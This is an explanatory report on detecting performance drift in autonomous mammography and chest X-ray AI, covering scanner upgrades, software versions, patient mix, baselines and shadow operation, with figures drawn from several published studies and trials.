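# Detecting Performance Drift in Imaging AI After Radiologists Stop Reading Routine Exams

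## What changes when no radiologist reads the routine exams

Hospitals and screening programmes use artificial intelligence (AI) software to look for disease in medical images, mainly chest X-rays and mammograms (breast X-rays). For most of its history, this software has been used alongside a radiologist, the doctor who interprets the images and signs the report. Since 2022, a few products have held European certification to report an exam as normal without a radiologist looking at it. In this practice, called autonomous reading, the AI issues the final result. An AI-cleared exam is one that the AI has reported as normal and that no radiologist reads.

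The main reason to stop having radiologists read routine exams is to save their time. According to Vara, a Berlin company that sells mammography AI, screening programmes read each mammogram twice although around 97% of them are normal, and radiologists are in short supply. But hospitals replace scanners, vendors update software and the mix of patients changes, so an AI that was accurate last year may not be accurate now. This is called drift, a term that can refer to a change over time in the exams, in the AI's outputs or in its accuracy. Accuracy can fall while the outputs look much the same as before.

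### From an exam to a normal call

An imaging AI is usually a neural network, a program that developers train on a large collection of past exams, each with a known answer called its label. Good labels are based on ground truth, the best available evidence of whether disease was present, such as a biopsy, a later diagnosis or the agreement of several experts. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until exams with disease tend to get high scores and healthy exams low ones. The trained network then computes a score for each new exam from its pixel values. According to Grand Challenge's *Vara*, a catalogue entry with details from the vendor, Vara's product uses the current mammograms, earlier images and the patient's history to produce a score and a recommendation about who should read the exam.

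The AI flags an exam when the exam's score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. Older products used the flag only to help a radiologist. Computer-aided detection software marks a suspicious region, and computer-aided diagnosis software adds a level of suspicion. In autonomous reading, the flag determines whether a radiologist sees the exam at all.

The AI's scores can shift even when the threshold for reporting an exam as normal is fixed. If the threshold is 0.10 and a new scanner produces slightly smoother images that lower every score by 0.02, the system will report every exam that would have scored between 0.10 and 0.12 as normal, without anyone having decided that it should.

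The table gives invented but plausible figures for 10,000 screening mammograms, 80 of them from women with cancer. That rate is consistent with British screening, where "less than 1%" of images show signs of cancer, according to the Xinhua report *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026).

| | Cancer present | No cancer | All exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the exam, a radiologist reads it | 76 | 3,924 | 4,000 |
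| AI clears the exam, nobody reads it | 4 | 5,996 | 6,000 |
| All exams | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

The basic measures all come from these cells:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased exams that the AI flags: 76 of 80, or 95%.
- *Specificity* is the share of healthy exams that the AI clears: 5,996 of 9,920, or about 60%. That looks poor, but a flag here only costs a radiologist's reading time.
- *Normal-call rate* is the share of all exams that the AI clears: 6,000 of 10,000, or 60%.
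- *Miss rate among cleared exams* is the share of AI-cleared exams in which disease was present: 4 of 6,000, or about 7 in 10,000.
- *Recall rate* is the share of screened people whom the programme calls back for more tests. If the radiologists call back 300 of the 4,000 women whose exams they read, it is 3%.

People often confuse the miss rate among cleared exams with one minus sensitivity. In the table, the AI misses 5% of cancers, yet fewer than one cleared exam in a thousand contains one. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds far more reassuring. In Tech Newsday's *NYC hospital chief says AI could take over some radiology work* (2026), David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network in New York State, puts wrong negative results among low-risk patients at about three in 10,000. That is a miss rate among cleared exams, and judging it requires knowing how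 many cancers there were to find. If a low-risk group had 10 cancers per 10,000 women, an AI that cleared nearly everybody and was wrong three times in 10,000 would miss about 3 cancers in 10.

### Why monitoring is easy while radiologists read everything

When a radiologist reads every exam, each report can serve as a label. The hospital can compare the AI's output with the reports and count disagreements by month, scanner or age group. It can do this before the AI affects anyone's care by running the AI on live exams while radiologists still read them all (shadow operation). Programmes with two readers also have records from arbitration, in which a third expert or a panel reviews the exam when the readers disagree about whether to call a woman back.

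These labels are imperfect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made this point in April 2026 when it rejected a request from the company Harrison.ai to exempt some kinds of radiology AI from review before sale. The petition had argued that radiologists readily notice when such software gets worse. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA disagreed because a patient's true disease status may be unknown until after a misdiagnosis, and a doctor looking at a screening mammogram cannot tell a correct flag from a false one without a biopsy.

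The objection holds for a single patient but matters less for monitoring, which looks for change across thousands of exams. If the AI and the radiologists disagreed on 5% of exams in spring and 9% in autumn, something has changed, possibly the radiologists rather than the AI, and the hospital can investigate.

### The missing half of the record

If radiologists stop reading the exams that the AI clears, the programme in the table still knows that the AI cleared 6,000 exams, but no longer knows that these divide into 5,996 and 4.

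Almost all of the lost information concerns missed cancers. All 3,924 false alarms still go to a radiologist, who recognizes most of them as healthy. If a software update makes the AI flag too many exams, the reading list grows and somebody complains, probably within days. When the AI misses a cancer, the woman gets a letter with a normal result, there is no second opinion to contradict it, and her database entry is identical to a healthy woman's. The cancer is found only when it causes symptoms or when she attends her next screen, which in Britain is three years later. (A cancer diagnosed between a negative screen and the next one due is an interval cancer.) Even then, somebody has to connect the diagnosis to the old exam. Registries that grade an AI against radiologists' reports can't catch the miss either, because these exams have no report.

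A little algebra shows how lopsided this is. Let *m* be the unknown number of cancers among the 6,000 cleared exams, and assume that the radiologists find all 76 among the flagged ones. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{76}{76+m}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{6000-m}{9924-m}.$$

With *m* = 0, sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 60.5%. With *m* = 40, sensitivity falls to 66%, while specificity barely changes, at 60.3%. The programme can therefore work out specificity to within a fraction of a percentage point from the records it still has, but it can't tell from them whether sensitivity is 100% or a dangerous 66%.

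If the AI starts missing more cancers, radiologists should find fewer. The programme counts the cancers they find, so this signal is worth watching, but it is weak. Suppose misses double from 4 to 8 per 10,000 women while the total number of cancers stays at 80. Radiologists now find 72 cancers instead of 76. A count of that size varies by about 9 (the square root of 76) from one batch of 10,000 women to the next through chance alone, so a drop of 4 can't be distinguished from chance variation. The normal-call rate also barely changes, rising from 60.00% to 60.04%.

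### Three kinds of drift

The images can change when a hospital buys a new mammography machine or the manufacturer updates the software that processes the raw picture. The same breast then produces different pixels. The AI learned from the older images, so its scores can shift, as they did in Aberdeen after a software upgrade.

*The mix of patients changes.* European screening programmes are widening the age range they invite, and Vara lists this among the things that can shift an AI's performance, along with new hardware and new sites. Errors can increase even if the AI handles each kind of patient as well as before. Suppose the programme in the table starts inviting older women, and cancers rise from 80 to 120 per 10,000 exams. With sensitivity still at 95%, missed cancers rise from 4 to 6, and the miss rate among cleared exams rises from about 7 to about 10 in 10,000.

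*The same image can come to indicate a different disease, or none.* Before 2020, a faint haze at the outer edges of the lungs on a chest X-ray had other likely explanations, but in the spring of 2020 it often meant COVID-19. A swollen lymph node in one armpit on a mammogram had been a possible sign of cancer, but a year later, after mass vaccination, it was often just a response to the injection. If an AI kept treating the node as suspicious, radiologists would notice the run of false alarms. If it kept treating the haze as unimportant, it would clear sick patients, and no radiologist would read their exams to catch the error.

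These differences affect what a hospital can detect without labels. Label-free monitoring looks for drift in images, accompanying data or AI outputs without knowing the diagnoses. It may detect new hardware, which alters the pixels, or an older population, which changes the ages recorded with the exams. It cannot detect a pure change in the link between image and disease, because the images and scores stay the same and only the patients' true diagnoses differ. In practice the cases overlap, since an epidemic that changes this link also brings in more patients with hazy lungs, but hospitals cannot rely on that overlap.

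### Where autonomous reading stands in late 2026

Chest X-rays were the first routine exams to be reported without a radiologist. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, went on sale in 2022, certified in the European Union as a class IIb device, the second-highest risk class. According to Sectra's *Oxipit*, the Swedish imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 and continues to develop the product. ChestLink reports and signs off adult chest X-rays in which it finds no abnormality, and sends the rest to the radiologists' worklist in order of priority. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* recommends ChestLink for departments that already run a "semi-autonomous" version and are ready to take normal exams off the list.

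Mammography followed in September 2026, when Vara obtained class IIb certification for what it calls autonomous triage. The certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms, and every exam that the AI doesn't classify as clearly normal still goes to at least one radiologist. Whether a programme may use it depends on national guidelines, and Vara doesn't expect any programme to switch immediately.

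The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM, the large German study Vara relies on, tested AI as an aid to radiologists rather than a replacement for them. All 463,094 women had their mammograms double-read, with AI support in 260,739 cases, and radiologists chose when to use the AI. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without. This is good evidence that radiologists do well with Vara's help, but only indirect evidence about exams that no radiologist reads.

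Researchers have tried removing low-risk mammograms from human reading, notably in the Spanish AITIC trial, but EDITH, the biggest trial now under way, keeps at least one human reader for every mammogram. It began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will enrol nearly 700,000 women over three years at a cost of £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three arms. One keeps the present two readers, one replaces the second reader with AI, and one uses an AI score to decide whether a mammogram gets one reader or two. The investigators also aim to develop a method for monitoring the AI after a national rollout, which suggests that they don't regard existing methods as sufficient.

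Some American hospital managers want to move faster. Mitchell Katz, who heads New York City's public hospital system, wants AI to read exams first and radiologists to see only the abnormal ones, once regulators allow it. He told a panel in March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" (quoted in Seth, *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*).

They don't yet appear to. The FDA did authorise an autonomous AI in 2018, but for diabetic eye disease, in photographs of the retina. In radiology, where AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* counts 76% of the 1,430 AI devices authorised up to December 2025, Seth says that current approvals cover decision support only. (Seth is an executive at Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists, but Katz's own "once regulators allow it" implies the same.)

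The newest American products are not autonomous either. In June 2026 the FDA gave its "breakthrough" designation to Aidoc software that would write preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its report-drafting software that November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation speeds up review but does not permit sale, and a radiologist still has to finalise each draft.

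Radiologists disagree about how much of this caution is necessary. At the Radiological Society of North America's meeting in December 2025, Saurabh Jha of the University of Pennsylvania compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a machine produces and no pathologist rechecks. Jha's former colleague Warren Gefter replied that autonomous AI would need reliable, continuous, real-time drift detection, and that such methods "frankly, do not exist currently", according to Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*. The comparison supports Gefter's position more than Jha's, because laboratories trust their blood counters only after regularly testing them on samples with known values, and an AI-cleared X-ray has no known value to check against.

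Nine months later, Vara credited its certificate largely to ATMON, a monitoring system of the kind Gefter had asked for. ATMON tracks each site's threshold setting, mammography hardware, software health, "daily performance signals", and cancer detection and recall rates, and it returns the site to full radiologist reading when these leave set limits. Vara doesn't say what the daily signals are. In a programme that uses autonomous triage, the cancer detection and recall rates come from the exams that radiologists still read.

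## How scanners, patients and software updates change an algorithm's results

How good a monitoring system needs to be depends on what it has to detect. The best documented case of a shift in an algorithm's results comes from Aberdeen, where researchers ran version 2.0.1 of the mammography AI Mia, made by the London company Kheiron, on three years of past screening mammograms and published the results in 2023. Later versions may behave differently, but similar shifts have since appeared in other products.

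### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

The researchers used 55,916 screens from April 2016 to March 2019. Radiologists had already read them all, so Mia's output did not affect anyone's care. Mia gives each exam a score between 0 and 1, and Kheiron's preset threshold was 0.1117. At that threshold, Mia would have called back 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the programme had called back. Mia flagged 438 of the 450 cancers that screening had found, but this is less impressive because it also flagged nearly half of all the women.

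Kheiron had never evaluated Mia on the machine that Aberdeen used, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions. The researchers therefore gave the company 16,204 of the screens, and Kheiron calculated a local threshold of 0.2938. Plotting the results at this threshold by month and machine showed that, on four of the five machines, the monthly share of women whom Mia would have called back jumped from 8.3–13.2% to 23.8–38.6%. The first human reader's monthly callback rate stayed in much the same range, 3.8–6.9% before the jump and 2.5–7.9% after it, and that reader's sensitivity and specificity rose slightly.

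Mia had not changed during the study. The jumps came on different dates on different machines, so a sudden change in the patients is unlikely to be the cause. The researchers found the cause in the image headers, the blocks of data in each image file that record the machine, the date, the software version and many of the settings. Each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, had no upgrade in the period.

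Kheiron needed a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for images from version 1.7 and 0.4319 for images from version 1.8. With the lower threshold, Mia would have called back too many women after the upgrade, and with the higher one it would have flagged too few of the older images. Because the machines were upgraded on different dates, the threshold had to match the machine that took each image. With both thresholds in place, Mia would have called back 13.0% of the women in the screens that Kheiron had not used for calibration. It flagged 277 of their 303 screen-detected cancers, compared with 261 for the first reader.

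Recalibration required cancer cases, and the upgraded machines had not yet found many, so the researchers had to add 35 to make the second threshold stable. The whole programme had found 450 cancers on five machines in three years, or about 30 per machine per year. A hospital that waits for enough of its own cases to recalibrate after an upgrade may therefore wait a long time.

The results of Google's mammography AI shifted in the same direction. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested it on 115,973 mammograms from five services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The AI would have called back 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions, the same scanner model as in Aberdeen, and 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic machine.

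The team then ran the AI in shadow operation at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, with thresholds based on images from around 2016. After two weeks, the AI was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers were calling back 3.8% and 5.3%. The team reset the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, while the first readers at both services were calling back 4.7%. The AI still ranked exams as well as before. Its AUC (area under the curve) stayed at 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen exam with cancer scored higher than a randomly chosen one without cancer 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kelly and colleagues attribute the gap between the AI and the readers to a combination of newer machines, a different mix of cases, and human readers who had become more sparing with recalls.

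### When scores fall instead of rising

The Aberdeen shift would have been obvious in a live programme because the AI's recalls roughly tripled. But a change in image processing could also lower scores.

In the invented programme from the previous section, the AI flags 4,000 of 10,000 mammograms, including 76 of the 80 with cancer. Suppose an upgrade lowers the scores, so that the AI flags 2,500 exams, 68 of them with cancer, and clears the other 7,500. Sensitivity drops from 95% to 85%, and the miss rate among cleared exams rises from about 7 to 16 in 10,000. Radiologists have 1,500 fewer exams to read, which is what the programme bought the AI for. They find 8 fewer cancers, a drop still within chance variation. The normal-call rate rises from 60% to 75%, a large enough change for a control chart to catch, provided that somebody treats the rise as a warning and not as a welcome cut in workload.

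Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran version 3.1 of iCAD's ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The product scores each exam from 0 to 100. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE machines and 3 on Philips machines, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and family history. An iCAD executive told them that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic equipment.

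With one threshold for all three makes of machine, the AI flagged 23.5% of the Siemens exams and 5.0% of the Philips exams. It missed 2 of the 62 screen-detected cancers on Siemens machines, 2 of 20 on GE and 12 of 33 on Philips. On its own, the Philips flag rate would suggest that the AI was working well, since 5% is close to the rate at which human readers call women back. Although the AI missed more than a third of the Philips cancers, the drop in the cancer detection rate on those machines was not statistically significant, because 33 cancers were too few.

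Separate thresholds helped only partly. Lowering the Philips threshold from 23 to 16 recovered four cancers but left eight unflagged, and Blum and colleagues conclude that some devices may have to go without AI. Their study compares different machines, not one machine before and after a change. However, one of their six sites replaced its machine during the study period, and a replacement like this can turn a difference between makers into drift within a hospital.

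*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader*, published in 2023, simulated replacing one of two human readers with AI and found the results no worse than with two human readers on any manufacturer's machines. However, a human still read every mammogram in that simulation and could make up for the AI's misses, a check that autonomous reading lacks.

### Images that look fine to a radiologist

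Mammography machines record raw data, then process it to adjust contrast and sharpen edges so that radiologists can see more. AI vendors train their products on the processed images because hospitals rarely keep the raw data. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* attributes the lack of stored raw data in the NHS programme to storage cost. Without the raw data, a hospital cannot reprocess last year's exams with upgraded software to measure what has changed.

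These settings vary widely. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected header data from 498 British machines of seven models. Each model had between two and seven software versions in use. Seven Fujifilm machines had five different processing setups between them, and one centre's Siemens machine had a setup found nowhere else in the audit. Siemens machines ran at 80% to 150% of the standard radiation dose, which affects image noise.

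The team followed the Hologic machines that one physics department tested from 2011 to 2024 and found between two and six software versions in use at any one time. An earlier form of the audit, *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems* (Mackenzie, Loveland and van Engen, 2025), lists what past updates have changed, including exposure control, contrast and the appearance of the skin edge. It also includes images of a plastic test object, taken five months apart on the same machine, that differ visibly after a change in the processing.

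According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* (2025), Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested how much image quality affects AI. They took 80 mammograms, half with cancer, and degraded them in five ways: blur, two kinds of noise, and contrast that was too high or too low. They made one set at the lowest quality that radiologists still accept and another at a realistic but unacceptable quality. Two commercial AI systems and 13 breast radiologists from five countries then judged the images.

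| Who judged the images | AUC at normal quality | AUC at the lowest quality radiologists accept | AUC at a quality they reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 13 radiologists | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| System A | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| System B | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

System B was better than the radiologists even on the worst images, so this is not a reason to remove it. But both systems had already declined on images that radiologists consider acceptable, so a hospital can't count on its staff to complain about image quality before the AI deteriorates. The damage also differs from Aberdeen's. In London the AI still ranked the exams as well as before, and new thresholds removed part of the excess recalls. When the AUC falls, the scores of cancers and healthy exams overlap more, and moving the threshold only trades missed cancers for false alarms. The sample was small and had a much higher proportion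 of cancers than real screening, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

### A new version of the AI

AI vendors also release new versions, which can change the results on every machine at once. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, a mammography AI from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, on the same 117,709 exams from the Norwegian screening programme. Because the exams were identical, any difference in the results comes from the AI. Transpara gives each exam a score from 1 to 10.

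The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the 737 cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Among these cancers, 58 rose to the top score and 11 dropped out of it, and both radiologists had rated 3 of those 11 as at least moderately suspicious. For the 200 interval cancers, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%, because 23 rose to the top score and 24 dropped out of it. The update also gave the top score to more of the 3,071 women whom the programme had called back and found healthy, raising the number from 774 to 963.

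BreastScreen Norway did not use Transpara for autonomous reading, but the study's score counts also show how the update would have affected a programme that did. If the programme had cleared every exam that scored from 1 to 7, which the researchers treat as low risk, its normal-call rate would have barely changed, because both versions put about 68% of exams in that band. The number of cancers among the cleared exams would have fallen from 93 to 77. The entire decrease would have been in cancers that radiologists had found, which fell from 32 to 10. Interval cancers rose from 61 to 67, a difference small enough to be chance.

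If the programme had cleared only exams with a score of 1, the update would have immediately cut its normal-call rate from 12.2% to 9.0%, and the number of cancers among the exams it cleared from 14 to 2. The update was an improvement under either clearing rule, but it would have looked like a malfunction under this one and like no change under the other. A hospital can tell an improvement from a malfunction only by running each new version on a fixed set of exams with known answers before it goes live. All the Norwegian images came from one model of Siemens machine, so the results may not carry over to others.

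### A different mix of patients

An AI's overall sensitivity is an average over the groups it serves. If *w* is a group's share of all cancers and *s* is the AI's sensitivity in that group, then

$$\text{overall sensitivity} = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots$$

An AI's overall sensitivity can fall when the mix of patients changes, even if its sensitivity within each group stays the same. Suppose the AI flags 97% of cancers in women with mostly fatty breasts and 85% in women with dense ones. If dense breasts account for 20% of cancers, overall sensitivity is 94.6%. If that share rises to 40%, sensitivity falls to 92.2%, and the AI misses about 6 of every 80 cancers instead of about 4.

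Density deserves the attention because dense tissue looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do, and can hide them. In a Norwegian study of 200,000 exams, which AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* describes, Transpara 2.1 had an AUC of 0.955 in the least dense breasts and 0.857 in the densest. The rate of interval cancers rose from 0.5 to 3.1 per 1,000 exams. When the researchers counted only the cancers that screening had found, the AI did about equally well at every density. A programme that grades its AI against radiologists' findings alone could therefore see no density problem at all. (Part of the decline is not the AI's fault, since some interval cancers leave no trace on the earlier mammogram and no reader could have flagged them.)

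Younger women tend to have denser breasts, so a programme that lowers its starting age from 50 to 45 should expect lower sensitivity from an unchanged AI. In the same study, 3.3% of Siemens exams and 6.7% of Hologic exams were in the highest density group. The difference may come from the machines or from the women, because Hologic's users were more often urban. A hospital that changes its scanner supplier and its catchment area at the same time will also struggle to separate the two effects.

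Evidence on other groups is less complete. Kelly and colleagues compared Google's AI with the first human reader by age, density, ethnicity and deprivation, and found no notable disparities. *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports weaker results for younger women and for Asian and Pacific Islander women in EMBED, an American collection of mammograms. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) found lower sensitivity on one GE scanner model in the same collection, though few of the exams came from that scanner model. These results are compatible, since an AI can be less accurate for a group and still match human readers who are also less accurate for that group.

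An AI's accuracy in subgroups is hard to measure because each subgroup has few cancers. Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing whether an AI matches human readers to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group. Their London trial found 73 in total. A hospital with a few machines could go for years without enough cancers in its smaller ethnic groups to notice that the AI had become worse for them.

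### Other kinds of imaging

The best-controlled test of a scanner upgrade outside mammography used shear wave elastography, a form of ultrasound that measures how fast a vibration travels through a breast lump. Cancers tend to be stiffer than harmless lumps, and stiff tissue carries the wave faster. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) trained several models on 1,288 patients measured with the original software. They then tested the models on 385 other patients, each measured with both the original and the updated software, so the lumps were the same and only the software differed.

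The average speed rose from about 3 metres per second to nearly 5. Two models improved with the new software (AUC rose from 0.902 to 0.941 and from 0.872 to 0.934), and one got worse (AUC fell from 0.894 to 0.847). All three were trained on the same data and went through the same upgrade, so a report that one vendor's AI stayed accurate after an upgrade is weak evidence that another vendor's will.

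Patients can affect an algorithm's results as much as software does. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software* (2025) gathers earlier tests of the product it evaluates, which looks for unsuspected blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. The product's sensitivity was 82.5%, 90.7% and 95.5% on routine scans from three hospital groups, and its specificity was at least 99.6% in all three. The lowest sensitivity is based on only about 40 clots, and chance alone could shift it by more than ten points either way, so the true spread is probably narrower than it looks.

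Reports of drift in everyday hospital use are still scarce. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe the monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms that the Mayo Clinic built for its own use, and note that few others have published practical experience. Reports are also scarce for chest X-rays, where autonomous reading began. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) lists changes in patients, hardware, diagnostic criteria and reporting standards as expected causes of drift.

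### Causes of drift and what each one moves

In the table, a fall in the normal-call rate means more exams for radiologists to read, and a rise means more exams that nobody reads.

| Cause | Measure that moves | Direction | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade of the scanner's software | Normal-call rate, because all the scores shift | Down in Aberdeen; up if scores fall | Overnight, one machine at a time |
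| New scanner model or maker | Normal-call rate, and with it sensitivity | Either way; a change from Siemens to Philips in St. Gallen would have raised the normal-call rate and lowered sensitivity | On the machine's first day |
| Blurrier or noisier images | AUC, so sensitivity, specificity or both | Down | Slowly as a detector ages, at once after a change of settings |
| New version of the AI | Scores of individual exams | Mixed; in Norway better for screen-detected cancers and level for interval cancers | Overnight, on every machine |
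| More patients with dense breasts | Sensitivity and the interval cancer rate | Sensitivity down, interval cancers up | Over years, or within months if the programme invites younger women |
| Disease becomes more common | Miss rate among cleared exams | Up, with sensitivity unchanged | Over years, or within weeks in an epidemic |
| The same image comes to indicate a different disease | Sensitivity or specificity, with the scores unchanged | Usually down | Within weeks in an epidemic or a vaccination campaign |

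## Setting a baseline before human reading stops

Researchers could measure the shifts in Aberdeen, St. Gallen and Norway because radiologists had read every exam. A hospital that wants to stop reading AI-cleared exams needs to record its own baseline while radiologists still read them all. The baseline should include how many exams the AI clears, how its scores are distributed, and how many of the cleared exams show disease. Anyone who suspects drift later will need these figures for comparison.

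*What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, published by the vendor Oxipit, describes how the company introduces its ChestLink product in stages. Oxipit first runs ChestLink on the hospital's past X-rays to estimate what share it could report alone. ChestLink then works on new exams under the supervision of hospital and company staff before it reports normal exams without a radiologist. Oxipit's product page adds that the test on past exams can cover a couple of years of X-rays and reports, and that staff examine possible misses case by case.

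Oxipit describes the supervised stage in two ways. On the product page, ChestLink runs in the background while radiologists report as usual, which is shadow operation. In the other account, it writes preliminary reports for staff to check. A radiologist who already sees a "normal" draft on the screen may be swayed by it, so agreement between the radiologist and the AI is weaker evidence that the AI is right. The baseline figures should therefore come from shadow operation. The hospital can then set its threshold and use supervised reporting as practice before the AI reports alone.

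### Testing on past exams

Past exams are valuable for a baseline because the hospital can look up what happened to the patient next. Kelly and colleagues followed the women in their British mammograms for 39 months. Google's AI had a sensitivity of 91.3% when they counted only the cancers that screening had found. When they also counted cancers that appeared later, its sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader. The AI and its threshold were the same in both calculations, so a baseline of "sensitivity 91%" is useful only if it includes what counted as a cancer and how long patients were followed.

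Local records may be too incomplete to set a baseline. Kelly and colleagues found that the screening services' own databases could be missing interval cancers, so they added known cases until each service matched its nationally reported rate.

A baseline is harder to set for chest X-rays, because there is usually no biopsy and the best available label is the old report. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a University Hospital Birmingham study in which Sonam Vadera and colleagues compared ChestLink with clinicians' reports on 82,761 chest X-rays. They used a language program to sort the reports into normal and abnormal. ChestLink cleared 9,821 exams. It called 426 exams normal that clinicians had reported as abnormal, and the team judged 15 of those disagreements clinically significant, or about 15 per 10,000 cleared exams.

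Most of the other disagreements may come from errors in the labels. Aditya Kale, who leads the hospital's algorithm audits, describes a larger set of X-rays from 2018 in *Dr. Aditya Kale*, an interview on the website of the vendor, Oxipit. ChestLink disagreed with the original reports in 4% of these cases, and the figure fell to 1% after a consultant radiologist reviewed them. A hospital that skips this review will record a baseline disagreement rate about four times too high, and might later mistake better record-keeping for an improvement in the AI.

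Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* reports that ChestLink processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision in the company's pilots, with zero clinically relevant errors. Oxipit's product page says ChestLink can report 15% to 40% of exams. Even at 15%, it would have cleared about 75,000 of those X-rays, and at the Birmingham rate there would have been about 115 significant misses among them. The pilot patients may have been healthier, or the pilots may have counted errors differently. Either way, a hospital can't use Oxipit's error rate as its own baseline.

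Even an AI with very high sensitivity can miss abnormalities in a sizable share of the exams it clears. In the Danish study *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), the radiologist Louis Plesner and colleagues tested a commercial AI on 1,529 patients, of whom 1,100 had abnormal chest X-rays. The AI flagged 1,090 of the abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the original radiology reports. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so 10 of the 130 exams it cleared were abnormal, or 1 in 13. Only one of those 10 was critical.

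The miss rate among cleared exams depends on how common disease is. If *p* is the share of patients with disease, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, then

$$\text{miss rate among cleared exams} = \frac{p\,(1-Se)}{p\,(1-Se) + (1-p)\,Sp}.$$

In the Danish hospitals *p* was 72%, which gives about 770 per 10,000. Oxipit says up to 80% of chest X-rays in primary care may be normal, so *p* could be as low as 20% there. With that value and the same AI, the formula gives about 80 per 10,000. A primary care clinic that used the hospitals' figure would be wrong by a factor of almost ten.

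### Running the AI in the shadows

Shadow operation can show how the AI handles this year's scanners and patients, which a test on past exams can't. In London, it exposed the outdated thresholds. Kale wanted a period of shadow operation in Birmingham before any live use, despite the good results on past exams.

Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran the commercial product Annalise CXR in shadow operation at five NHS hospital sites for 12 months. It cleared 12,422 of 63,083 adult chest X-rays, or 20%. About 6% of the cleared exams, roughly 750, were abnormal according to the radiologists' reports. The team discarded 412 of these disagreements because the program that sorted the reports had misread them. Experts reviewed the rest and found 31 clinically significant misses.

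Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 exams. That total includes 50,661 exams that the AI flagged and so could not have missed. Among the exams it cleared, the miss rate is 0.25%, or 25 per 10,000. Both rates are correct, but later audits will sample cleared exams, so only the 0.25% can serve as their baseline.

The best evidence for mammography comes from the Spanish trial AITIC, described in OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Researchers enrolled 31,301 women at the screening unit in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024 and evaluated every exam with two strategies. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each exam without AI. In the AI strategy, exams that Transpara 1.7 scored 7 or less counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. For the cleared exams, the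 trial amounted to shadow operation, because two radiologists still read them under the standard strategy.

| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Exams that the AI cleared | none | 19,917 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy found 15.2% more cancers and saved 63.6% of the readings, but it raised the recall rate by 14.8%. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the strategy non-inferior on recalls only if they rose by no more than 5% in relative terms, so it failed that test. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that it passed, which is inconsistent with the 5% margin.

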